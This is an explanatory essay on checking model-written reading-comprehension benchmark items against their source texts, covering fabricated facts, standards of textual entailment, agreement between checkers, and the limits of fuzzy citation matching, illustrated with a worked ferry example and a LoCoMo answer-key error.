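# Checking model-written benchmark answers against the source text

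## How models write reading-comprehension items and what has to be checked

Developers use reading-comprehension benchmarks to measure how well AI systems read. Each *item* in a benchmark includes a *source text*, a question about that text, and a *reference answer* that the benchmark's builders consider correct. The source text alone should determine the answer. The system being tested receives the text and the question and produces an answer, which a program scores by comparing it with the reference answer.

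People used to write most reading-comprehension items by hand, which is quick enough when the source text is a paragraph from an encyclopedia but much slower when it is a long document. Many recent benchmarks use source texts of 100,000 tokens or more, roughly the length of a novel. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The documents in *XL-DocBench* (2026), which include annual reports, regulations and clinical guidelines, average 297 pages and about 227,000 tokens. Someone who writes a question about such a document has to read it, work out the answer and mark the places that support it. A second person then has to check the result.

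For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) recruited 97 human annotators to write 503 multiple-choice items. They paid 100 yuan for each accepted item, with up to 50 more for length and 50 more for difficulty. Reviewers earned 25 yuan per item. Some questions would have taken a reviewer several hours of reading, so reviewers could reply "I don't know" after 15 minutes. They then judged the item using the annotator's answer and evidence, which takes far less time than finding the answer alone.

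That difference in effort is the main argument for letting a model write the draft. The model reads the whole document in minutes, and people spend their time on checking. Benchmark builders handed work over to models in stages. *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) used a model only to extract the values of key attributes from financial reports, so that annotators could write questions without returning to the full text. In *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote the questions and 13 people supplied the answers and the evidence. In *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a typical recent case, models drafted the whole item and experts verified it. When the same team built items from 50 documents in different ways, the time needed rose steeply with document length if people did all the work, but slowly if they checked model drafts.

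Drafts without human checks are cheaper still, but many are poor. *XL-DocBench* lists the usual defects: questions that can be answered from a single passage, vague questions about the whole document, and answers without clear evidence. Of its 3,550 model-written candidates, 2,104 passed expert verification.

### The parts of a model-written item

Chen and colleagues asked their drafting models to write three questions for each document. For each question, the model also had to provide a reference answer, a step-by-step solution that cites the supporting text, and a design rationale. The rationale explains how the question fits the intended task, which information in the document it draws on, and why the answer is unique and verifiable.

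These written steps form the *solution trace*, the drafting model's account of how it reached the reference answer. The model generates the trace as text, like the answer, so the trace may contain its own errors and need not match the computation that led to the answer. An *evidence passage* is the part of the source text that the model cites for a particular statement.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, have the model write only a question, an answer and a short justification. The justification is meant to make the model less likely to write a wrong answer, and is not given to the tested systems. In *YourBench* (2025), items include citations, and a program uses approximate string matching to check whether the cited words occur in the source. A match shows that the passage exists, but not that it supports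 the answer or that the answer needs it. In *XL-DocBench*, the automatic pipeline proposed more evidence than experts considered necessary, an average of 9.13 pages per question compared with the 2.30 that the experts marked after reading the documents.

### A small example

The following item is short enough to check by eye. The source text has four sentences:

- (S1) The ferry left Harwick at six on Sunday evening.
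- (S2) The harbour office, the only place that sells tickets, closes at five on Sundays.
- (S3) Mara reached the quay at half past five that evening.
- (S4) Her coat was found in the second-class cabin the next day.

The question is: when Mara reached the quay, could she still buy a ticket? The reference answer is no. The model's solution trace has three steps:

- (T1) Mara reached the quay at half past five with a red suitcase.
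- (T2) So she was too late to buy a ticket.
- (T3) She therefore crossed without a ticket.

The first step in checking a trace is to divide it into *claims*, statements that can be checked one at a time. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* recommends doing the same with answers, because it shows exactly which parts are unsupported. Step T1 contains two claims. S3 supports the time of Mara's arrival, but nothing in the source mentions a suitcase, so the red suitcase is a *fabricated fact*, a claim presented as coming from the source text but not found there.

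Step T2 is true, but it does not follow from the earlier steps in the trace. T1 gives only the time of arrival, and concluding that half past five is too late also requires knowing when the office closes. S2 gives the closing time, but the trace never mentions it. This fault is a *jump in reasoning*. A checker can easily repair it here by inserting S2.

T3 cannot be repaired this way. Mara came too late for the office, and her coat turned up in a cabin, but she may have bought her ticket on Saturday, or stayed ashore while a friend carried the coat aboard. T3 is an *unsupported inference*, a conclusion drawn from statements in the source text that do not justify it.

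The reference answer is still correct. S1 gives the day as Sunday, S2 gives the closing time and the only point of sale, and S3 places Mara on the quay half an hour after closing. A builder who checked only the answer would accept the item along with its defective trace, but rejecting every item with a defective trace would discard a sound question and a correct answer.

AI systems often give correct answers with incomplete support. Feng and colleagues asked systems to give the pages, the regions on those pages and the facts behind each answer. No system supplied a complete chain of evidence for more than 29 percent of its correct answers. Judging the reasoning by this result would overstate how often it was bad, because the result also counts failures to mark the right region of a page, the step at which the systems did worst. Still, a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning given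 with it is sound.

When only the question and answer go into the benchmark, the trace just helps the person who checks them. But a developer who trains another model on the steps also trains it on any errors they contain. The pipeline in *DocTrace* (2026) prepares such training material, so it checks whether the cited pages suffice to answer the question, whether each step follows from the steps before it, and whether deriving the answer again from the evidence gives the same result.

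### Support, entailment and truth

A checker looks for whether the source *entails* the claim. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. Logicians require that no possible situation make the first text true and the second false. Work on language mostly uses a looser standard, the judgement of an ordinary reader. In the ferry example, S2 states the regular hours of the office, but a clerk might have stayed late on that particular Sunday. The answer "no" is therefore not certain by the strict standard, though an ordinary reader would give it without hesitation.

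An answer or a trace is *grounded* when the source text supports every claim in it. The ferry answer is grounded, but the trace is not. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* points out that an answer can agree with general knowledge and still contradict the document, for instance where a contract defines a term unusually. Many real ferries sell tickets on board, and a system that relied on this would answer yes, but S2 rules out onboard sales for Harwick.

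For some questions, the only grounded answer is "the text does not say". For example, the four sentences don't establish whether Mara crossed that evening, so a reference answer of yes or no would be a *speculative answer*.

### What a wrong reference answer does

If the ferry item went into a benchmark with the answer yes, every system that read the text correctly would lose a point, and a system that misread it in the same way as the drafting model would gain one. Measurements from neighbouring fields show both effects. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports how 16 systems that turn questions into database queries scored before and after the benchmark's annotations were corrected. On average, the correction changed 16.4 of a system's results from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, and it changed the order of the systems. Errors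 in the answer key may affect strong systems most, because these systems make fewer real mistakes and the key therefore accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors. In the image-recognition study *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), about half of the best model's errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

Items with wrong keys do a second kind of harm when developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a question, a program gives 1 to each answer that matches the reference and 0 to the others, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the key to the ferry item is wrongly "yes", and the model answers "no" seven times and "yes" once. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used method, subtracts the group's mean reward (0.125) from each reward and divides by the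 standard deviation (0.354). The wrong answer then has a weight of +2.47 and each correct answer a weight of −0.35, so training pushes the model towards the misreading.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong reference answers harm training. They trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong, after removing the 16.4 percent of supposedly wrong answers that they could not confirm as wrong. Its accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than that of the same model trained on clean answers. When one answer in ten was wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points. Earlier studies had found training robust to such errors, which Zhu and Kang attribute partly to correct answers hidden among the supposedly wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards,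 Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, and that verifying the answers again is the only remedy shown to work for wrong reference answers. The second conclusion rests only on Zhu and Kang's experiments, which concern mathematics and database queries. The mechanism is not specific to those subjects, though the size of the loss may differ for reading comprehension.

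Developers already train on reading items of this kind. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, combine about 9,000 synthetic items with some 14,000 from existing collections, including LongBench Pro. They discard a synthetic item if a small model answers it correctly in fewer than half of eight attempts and a larger model in fewer than a quarter, reasoning that the stored answer is probably wrong. This filter would probably discard the wrongly keyed ferry item, along with sound items that are very hard, but it would keep an item if the models tend to give the same wrong answer as the key. Reuse also carries errors from one collection to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes faulty answers from older benchmarks that reappear in newer ones because later builders treated the original label as settled.

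### Checkers and how far they agree

A *checker* is a person or a program that judges whether the source text supports the claims. Checkers make mistakes too, and builders commonly give the same claims to two or more of them and compare the labels. The simplest measure is the share of identical labels, but it flatters checkers when nearly all claims are sound. Suppose that checkers A and B judge 100 claims:

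| | B: supported | B: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 85 | 5 |
| A: not supported | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims. Each of them, however, labels 90 percent of the claims "supported", and two people who handed out labels at random in that proportion would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa removes this part. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

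κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. If each checker had rejected half of the claims, the same 90 percent raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Unless otherwise stated, *agreement* means a figure corrected for chance in this way.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing published figures. In *pdfQA*, Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 200 model-written question-answer pairs that had survived automatic filters. They report 93 percent agreement and judge 88 percent of the pairs entirely correct. If each annotator accepted 88 percent, chance alone would produce about 79 percent agreement, and kappa would be about 0.67, which is respectable but looks less impressive than 93 percent.

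Cohen's formula covers two checkers. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups, and Chen and colleagues report a value of 0.76 for three experts who scored the quality of their items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works when some checkers skipped some claims or when the labels form a scale, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. For the table above, alpha is 0.45, slightly above kappa because alpha includes a correction for small samples.

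None of these statistics measures whether the labels are right. Two checkers who both overlook the red suitcase will agree about T1 and both be wrong. Builders therefore also need the *residual error rate*, the share of items still faulty after checking. They usually estimate it by re-examining a sample of finished items, and for pdfQA the estimate is about 12 percent.

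## What it means for a text to support an answer

Two careful checkers can both read the four sentences correctly and still label the ferry answer differently if one applies the strict standard of entailment and the other applies the ordinary reader's standard. More practice in close reading won't resolve this, because they disagree about what counts as support. The benchmark's builder has to choose a standard before a figure for agreement between checkers means much.

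### Strict entailment and the ordinary reader

Semanticists define entailment using possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment* (Garoufi, 2007) gives the textbook definition: a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible world where the text is true. So the text does not entail the ferry answer "no" if there is even one world where the text is true and the clerk stayed late that Sunday.

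The definition is precise but fits people's judgements about texts badly. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, collects the mismatches. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. But the axioms of arithmetic strictly entail theorems that no ordinary reader could derive from them. A text that contradicts itself strictly entails everything, because it is true in no possible world, so under this definition an annual report with two different revenue figures for the same year would support any answer to any question.

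Ido Dagan and colleagues needed a more usable definition for *recognising textual entailment* (RTE), a series of competitions that began in 2005, in which programs judged whether one short text supports another. The US standards institute, NIST, repeated their definition in its *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009) for the fifth round. Under this definition, a text T entails another text H when a typical reader of T "would infer that H is most likely true". By this standard, the ferry text supports the answer "no".

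What the standard allows depends on the reader's sense of what usually happens. In one of NIST's examples, someone in the text says that the trial of the novelist Orhan Pamuk is expected to start on December 16. Under the guidelines, this does not entail that Pamuk went to court that day, because trial dates often change. But a closing hour also describes only what normally happens. A checker who accepts the ferry answer and rejects the one about Pamuk is assuming that offices keep their hours more reliably than courts keep their dates. That is probably true, but the checker knows it from experience, not from either text.

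Probability alone cannot decide whether a text supports an answer, though. Korman and colleagues imagine a text that says only that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. He almost certainly lost, yet the text leaves open who won, and they deny that it entails his loss. Most readers would still accept the ferry answer even though the clerk might stay late one Sunday in a hundred, far more often than one in a million. Any probability threshold low enough to accept the ferry answer would therefore also accept John's loss. Korman and colleagues instead drop "most likely" and require that a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself.

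The revised definition also replaces "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring", so that it covers conclusions nobody draws unprompted. A reader would be justified in inferring that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing from a text in which he is enjoying a relaxing bath, though hardly any reader would think of it. This suits benchmarks, whose questions often concern things a reader would not have noticed without being asked. The definition depends heavily on the word "justified". Korman and colleagues explain it roughly as what is reasonable given the reader's knowledge, which leaves borderline cases to judgement.

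The ordinary reader's standard makes the checker's work harder than the strict one does, because text elsewhere in the document can cancel an ordinary inference but not a strict entailment. Korman and colleagues quote a children's book in which a tree was happy, "but not really". Similarly, suppose the ferry text had a fifth sentence stating that the office had stayed open until six that Sunday. S2 would still be true as a statement of the regular hours, but the answer "no" would be wrong. A checker who reads only the evidence passage can therefore approve an answer that the document as a whole does not support.

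A chain of ordinary inferences is also not always an ordinary inference itself. Each step of a long proof may be obvious from the one before, even though the theorem is not obvious from the axioms. When each step is only likely, doubt accumulates too. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. So someone who judges every step of a solution trace "most likely true" may still have no good reason to accept the final answer.

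### "According to the source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a third standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* meets this standard relative to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

A statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can test it against the source. "He was 25 years old" does not, because it leaves out who and when. In a conversation about George Harrison's first album, it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and annotators test that fuller statement. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators first read the model's output without the source and judge whether they could understand it. Only then did annotators see the source and judge whether it supported all of the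 information in the output. The order matters because people who already have the source tend to repair an unclear statement without noticing. The whole output failed if even one detail was unsupported or if the wording was misleading because it left out context.

Short reference answers need the same expansion. The ferry answer "no" means something like "When Mara reached the quay on Sunday evening, she could no longer buy a ticket." Most people would probably affirm that sentence with "according to the text" in front of it. However, Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. An annotator who takes this instruction literally may be unwilling to assume that the office kept its hours. The definition refers to a "chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the evaluation decides whether to allow that assumption.

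The test's main practical benefit is that it specifies what annotators should compare and keeps their attention on the source rather than on the world. Annotators can still disagree when they use it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) models its labels for the factual steps of reasoning chains on this test and reports an alpha of 0.49.

Benchmark builders can often avoid the dispute by rewording the question. Strict and ordinary readers can both accept "yes" as the answer to "By its usual Sunday hours, had the ticket office closed when Mara reached the quay?"

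### The dispute over exact limits

After the first RTE competition, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) argued in *Local Textual Inference* that the organisers should specify more exactly which inferences count. They distinguished several ways in which authors commit themselves to a claim. An author who writes that Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night is also committed to his being there that night, because the first claim entails the second. An author can also take a claim for granted, which linguists call a conventional implicature. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both commit the author to Bush's being right. A conversational implicature is weaker and rests on the expectation that cooperative authors say as much as they know. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that others survived, but the author can withdraw that suggestion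 without contradiction. Readers also draw on general knowledge of the world, which Zaenen and colleagues admitted was harder to delimit.

Zaenen and colleagues then went through the competition's examples and found labels that no single policy seemed to explain. One text mentioned BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease", and the organisers accepted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for it. Another text quoted Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana, and mentioned his "Teen Spirit", but the organisers rejected the claim that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. Both claims need a fact from outside the text. Other labels were mistakes. One text said that green cards were becoming more difficult to obtain, and the organisers accepted that they were now difficult to obtain, although something can become harder and still be easy. Zaenen and colleagues proposed adding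 made-up sentence pairs that would each test a known type of inference.

According to Garoufi, Christopher Manning objected in 2006 that drawing boundaries around a natural task could make it worse, and that artificial sentences could make the resulting systems less useful. The abstract of a talk by Manning for Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* similarly describes the task as drawing conclusions from any text as a human would, using whatever common sense that takes. Crouch and others replied that natural and constructed examples both have a place. They pointed to an annotation scheme that records whether the text makes a claim true, false or unknown, whether the inference is strict or only plausible, and whether it rests on language or on knowledge of the world. Garoufi finds the last distinction crude and notoriously hard to define precisely.

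Manning seems right that no list of inference types will capture everything a competent reader does with a text. But the complaint about the labels still holds, because an answer key that allows outside facts in one item but not in the next is unfair to the systems it scores. A benchmark builder can record whether an inference is strict or plausible without a theory of ordinary inference. A builder who marks the ferry answer "plausible" can later keep the item, reword it or report scores on such items separately.

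### What a checker may add to the text

Readers always need some outside knowledge to find support for an answer in a text, if only the meanings of its words. NIST allows a claim to be entailed by the text and the reader's knowledge together, but not by that knowledge alone. This rule excludes questions such as whether ferries travel on water, which can be answered without the source text. NIST also barred annotators from using facts about the same events that they had learned elsewhere. Pamuk's trial did start on December 16, and another document in the collection reported it, but annotators could not use that report to justify inferring the start date from the expected date.

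The ferry item calls for several kinds of addition:

| What the checker adds | Example | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | "The only place that sells tickets" excludes a machine on the quay | Strict and ordinary readers |
| Clock and arithmetic | Half past five is thirty minutes after five | Strict and ordinary readers |
| Customs | Offices usually keep their stated hours | Ordinary readers |
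| Facts about similar cases | Many ferries sell tickets on board | Neither, because S2 excludes it |

A checker can use knowledge of the calendar, like knowledge of the clock, to judge whether a text supports an answer. Zaenen and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate knowledge of the calendar from knowledge of the language, and they would also allow stable, widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq.

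When an answer requires arithmetic, the difficulty often lies in deciding which numbers to combine. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, the sum of the three. To accept the claim, a reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions, although the text specifies this only for the first. The same risk arises with questions about financial reports when the figures being added might cover different periods or different parts of a company.

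Specialist knowledge varies between readers. From "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", a chemist can infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but most other people cannot. Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers. For a benchmark built on clinical guidelines or regulations, the builder should therefore specify the intended reader, and the checkers should know what that reader knows. Otherwise a lay checker will reject sound items, and an expert may accept steps that the text does not contain.

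One of the annotation rules that Garoufi lists for the RTE data allows knowledge typical of a text's readers but excludes highly specific knowledge. The rule can be sharpened by asking whether the added fact concerns the language and the world in general, or the particular people and events in the text. General knowledge would help with any document that used the same words, whereas knowledge of those particulars can replace the reading that the question is supposed to test. This distinction might even justify the two labels that Zaenen and colleagues contrasted, since BSE is a vocabulary item and the authorship of a song is a fact about one band, though someone could object that a song's title is vocabulary too. The distinction helps in most cases, but a benchmark builder still needs to write down rulings on the awkward ones so that checkers decide them the same way.

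### Support and truth

A text can support a false claim. A pamphlet whose author asserts that the earth is flat supports that claim. Zaenen and colleagues distinguish an author's commitment to a claim from the claim's truth, which a text alone can never establish. Rashkin and colleagues likewise ask annotators to judge only attribution, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. If the closing time in S2 were a misprint, "no" would still be the right reference answer to the ferry question.

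Checkers must also notice who is making a claim. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to the claim about Ames, while "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not. In the first RTE data, the organisers treated a claim attributed to al Qaida, that the group had kidnapped an American, as support for the kidnapping itself, which Zaenen and colleagues count as an error. The same error is easy to make with novels, where characters lie, and with court judgments that set out one party's case at length before rejecting it.

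The opposite case, a true claim that the text does not contain, is harder to catch because a checker who knows the subject will recognise the claim as correct. An audit published in September 2026 gives some idea of how common this can be. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about recent machine-learning papers and cites pages for each answer. Chauhan suspected that the underlying model might sometimes answer from memory, so he had the same model compare each answer component with the raw text of its own cited pages and count true but unstated claims as unsupported. It found support for 39 of 67 components.

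Unsupported answers were right about as often as supported ones:

| | Supported, and right | Unsupported, and right |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Free form | 8 of 14 | 5 of 12 |

The sample is too small to establish Chauhan's conclusion that support and correctness are close to independent on this data. Only four of the 41 multiple-choice answers are wrong, three of them supported and one unsupported. If four errors were distributed at random over the 41 answers, the unsupported group would contain one or none about 49 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from roughly 18 percentage points in favour of supported answers to 24 points in favour of unsupported ones, so support could still matter a good deal for correctness.

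In the audit, 15 of the 37 correct multiple-choice answers (41 percent) lacked support in their cited pages. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 26 percent. Some of these answers may not have come from memory, since the model could have guessed, eliminated options, or read the right page and cited the wrong one. The auditor may also have made mistakes. But in a system like this one, checking that an answer is correct clearly doesn't replace checking that its cited pages support it. Scores based on answers alone give developers little reason to add the second check. If Chauhan's system had withheld every unsupported multiple-choice answer, its accuracy would have fallen from 90.2 to 53.7 percent, because the metric counts a blank as an error.

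### Why the source text alone should settle the answer

If an unsupported answer is often correct, a builder might wonder why it should not stay in the key. The case against it has four premises:

1. Builders publish reading-comprehension scores to show how well systems draw conclusions from a source text.
2. A system that reads the text correctly, and adds only what the intended reader knows, arrives at the answers that the text supports.
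3. When the text does not support the reference answer, such a system can reach it only by luck, by outside knowledge or by making the same mistake as the drafter.
4. An item that gives its point for luck, outside knowledge or a shared mistake makes the score a worse measure of reading.

The source text alone should therefore support every reference answer. "Alone" here means without further facts about the matter in question, since premise 2 already includes the intended reader's general knowledge.

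Premise 1 limits which benchmarks the argument covers. A benchmark for medical assistants may rightly require the system to combine a patient's file with what doctors know, and its builders should then describe it as a test of both. Premise 2 is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that correct readers reach the same answer. On the ferry question, they do so only after the builder has decided whether customary office hours count. Premises 3 and 4 seem secure, but they don't cover the case where a system already knows a supported answer, for instance because the source text is a famous novel. The second half of NIST's rule, that knowledge alone must not suffice, covers this case, and builders can test for it by asking the question without the text.

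The main objection to requiring strict entailment is that it removes the questions that test deep reading. Skilled readers catch irony, infer motives and notice what an author has avoided saying. Zaenen and colleagues mention a letter of recommendation that praises the candidate's handwriting but doesn't mention their intellect. The letter doesn't strictly entail a low opinion of the candidate, but someone who misses the hint has misread it. Knowledge of the world is just as hard to exclude. Garoufi reports that Clark and colleagues examined a quarter of the positive pairs in the third RTE competition and found that the vast majority needed a significant amount of world knowledge. A benchmark builder who insisted on strict entailment might be left with questions that a search function could answer.

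This is a good objection to strict entailment, but the argument requires only support. By the ordinary reader's standard, the hint in the letter supports the reference answer, provided that the answer describes the letter ("the writer implies a low opinion") and not the candidate ("the candidate is unintelligent"). Depth also doesn't always require a large inference. The ferry answer combines three sentences. If they were a hundred pages apart, it would be hard to find them and see that they belong together, but each step would still be small.

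The reply does not justify keeping every question. Competent readers who know a whole novel may still disagree about why a character left home, and the text leaves some questions open. A benchmark that scores against one stored answer has to drop such questions under any of the three standards. Dropping them reduces coverage, but keeping them would reward systems for sharing the drafting model's interpretation, which is a poor test of deep reading.

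## Fabricated facts

A *fabricated fact* is a detail that is presented as coming from the source text but does not appear there, such as Mara's red suitcase. The term does not imply intent to deceive. It also covers a detail that someone adds when answering from memory, mistakenly believing they read it.

### Kinds of fabricated fact

The ferry text can illustrate most kinds:

| Kind | Claim in a trace | What the source text contains |
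|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Mara reached the quay at half past four | S3 gives half past five |
| Added detail | Mara carried a red suitcase | Nothing about luggage |
| Invented quotation | According to S2, "no tickets are sold after five" | These words do not occur |
| Invented reference | S5 gives the fare | There is no S5 |

Added details take more work to check than contradictions. A checker can refute a contradiction by pointing to one sentence in the source, but has to search the whole text to confirm that an added detail appears nowhere in it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls contradictions *intrinsic* hallucinations and additions *extrinsic* ones. This usage is common but not universal. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), "extrinsic" describes statements with no basis in the model's training data, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds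 no agreed definition even of "hallucination". Published rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers checked the claims against the same kind of reference.

A fabricated fact can also be true. *The Map of Misbelief* gives the example of a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The model is right about Google but contradicts the text. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe a text that mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid without naming the asteroid, and a summary that correctly adds the name, Ryugu. Such details can come from the model's memory, another document or metadata stored with the text, but they are faults in a reference answer wherever they come from.

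Quotation marks indicate the source's exact words. "The office shuts at five on Sundays" is a good paraphrase of S2, but if a trace presents those words as a quotation from S2, the quotation is fabricated, even if the answer is right.

*HAD* (2025), which classifies model errors by comparing them with the real world, separates invented people and things from invented statements about real ones. This distinction is also useful when checking a trace against a source text. Searching the text for names exposes an invented purser named Dahl. It doesn't expose an invented claim that Mara argued with the clerk, because both people are in the text and only the argument is invented.

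A paraphrase may share few words with the source and still be grounded. For example, "Mara got there thirty minutes after closing time" adds nothing to S2 and S3. A misreading gets the meaning of a real sentence wrong, as when a trace cites S2 for the claim that the office *opens* at five. The claim contradicts the text, so it counts as a fabricated fact, but a checker can usually repair it by changing a word. The source has nothing to replace the red suitcase with, so the checker can only delete it.

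Some misreadings wrongly combine details from the source. In another example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the text calls a space mission groundbreaking, but the summary calls the research done afterwards groundbreaking. Such a claim is unsupported even if every word of it appears in the source.

### The Ferrari in LoCoMo

LoCoMo, a benchmark that Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, tests how well systems remember long conversations between two people. One of its reference answers is "Ferrari 488 GTB". *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, compared the answer key with the conversations and found that the relevant conversation refers to the car only as "this beauty", while the image caption reads "a red sports car". The car's name appears only in an internal field that holds the search string for a stock photo. The tested systems never see that field.

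The answer may well be true of the picture, since a search for a Ferrari 488 GTB probably returned a picture of one. This makes the error easy to miss, and a checker who opens the raw data file will find the name there and may approve the answer. A person writing reference answers with the same file open can copy the name as easily as a model can, so answers need to be checked against the source text whether a person or a model wrote them.

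EvalScope's *LoCoMo* adapter, a program for running the benchmark, gives systems the captions but not the images. A system that reads everything it receives can therefore answer "a red sports car" at best. EvalScope scores answers by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference answer) and recall *R* (the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer):

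F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

"A red sports car" shares no words with "Ferrari 488 GTB", so it scores 0. A system that guesses "Ferrari" scores 0.5, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. The item rewards guessing a make of car that the conversation never mentions.

The builder could change the answer to "a red sports car" if the question allows it, or drop the item. Such errors are among the 99 that penfieldlabs found in the answer key. To prevent them, a builder can save the exact text that tested systems will receive, including captions, and give drafters and checkers only that text.

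### Matching quotations to the source

Detecting fabricated facts starts with requiring a citation for every claim. *YourBench* instructs the drafting model to cite exact spans from the source passage, and gives an item without citations a score of 0. *OpenNovelty* (2026) applies a similar rule in a system that judges whether research papers are new. The system withdraws a decision that an earlier paper refutes a novelty claim if it cannot verify the quoted evidence.

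A program then searches for the quotation in the source. An exact search would reject good quotations over a stray hyphen or a line break, so builders usually accept approximate matches. YourBench compares the citation *c* with every substring *s* of the passage and keeps the best result:

PartialRatio(c) = max over s of 100 × 2 · LCS(c, s) / (|c| + |s|)

Here |c| and |s| are lengths in characters, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. A perfect copy scores 100. An item's citation-grounding score is the average over its citations, divided by 100, and YourBench keeps the item if this score exceeds 0.85.

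Suppose a trace cites S3 word for word but cites S2 as "closes at six on Sundays". The closest substring of S2 is "closes at five on Sundays". The two strings have 24 and 25 characters and share 22 of them in order, so the citation scores 2 × 22 / 49 = 0.90. S3 scores 1, so the average is 0.95 and the item passes with a false closing time.

A faithful citation can do worse. "The harbour office closes at five on Sundays" omits the clause in the middle of S2 but contains no error, and its best match scores only 0.76. YourBench's appendices also contain a second definition, which counts only the longest unbroken block that the two strings share and considers only substrings at least as long as the citation. The choice of definition changes the results:

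| Citation of S2 | Gaps allowed | Unbroken block only |
|---|---|---|
| "closes at five on Sundays" (exact) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "closes at six on Sundays" (false) | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| "The harbour office closes at five on Sundays" (shortened) | 0.76 | 0.59 |

If gaps are allowed, no threshold can reject the false citation and keep the shortened one, because the false one scores higher. At 0.85, the stricter definition rejects the citation with the false time, but also the one with the harmless omission. Lowering its threshold to 0.5 would separate these two citations, but would also accept a full copy of S2 with "six" in place of "five", which scores about 0.8. Character matching measures how much text was copied, so it can miss a change of one short word that reverses a sentence's meaning.

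Averaging can also let an invented citation through. If an item has three exact citations and an invented one that scores 0.45 through chance overlap of letters, the average is 0.86 and the item passes. Applying the threshold to each citation separately would prevent this.

Other matching methods make different mistakes. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, checks quotations by searching the King James Bible for four-word fragments. On the ferry text, this works better than YourBench's score because S2 contains no four-word fragment of "closes at six on Sundays" but does contain "closes at five on" from the shortened citation. But a longer quotation with one altered word would still contain intact fragments, so the result would depend on how many matches the program requires.

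The code printed in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) compares a quotation with the entire passage instead of its best-matching part. It labels a similarity of 0.8 or more "exact", 0.5 to 0.8 a paraphrase, and anything lower a misquotation. S2 has 81 characters, so an exact copy of its last 25 letters and spaces would score 2 × 25 / (25 + 81) = 0.47 and count as a misquotation.

### Looking up names, numbers and dates

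The false closing time shows why a checker should also compare every name, number and date in a claim with the source. The comparison has to start from the cited passage, because a search of the whole ferry text for "six" would match the ferry's departure time. The checker has to recognise different forms of the same value, such as "half past five" and "17:30", or 1.2 million and 1,200 thousand.

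Even a careful look-up of names, numbers and dates can still miss errors. In one example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the company Philips sells 250,000 units on Amazon and the police investigate Philips. The summary reports that the police investigated Amazon after "a record number of sales". The look-up would find Amazon in the text, though in a different role, and would skip "record" because it is not a name, number or date. Someone still has to read the claim against the passage and check that the passage supports each descriptive word.

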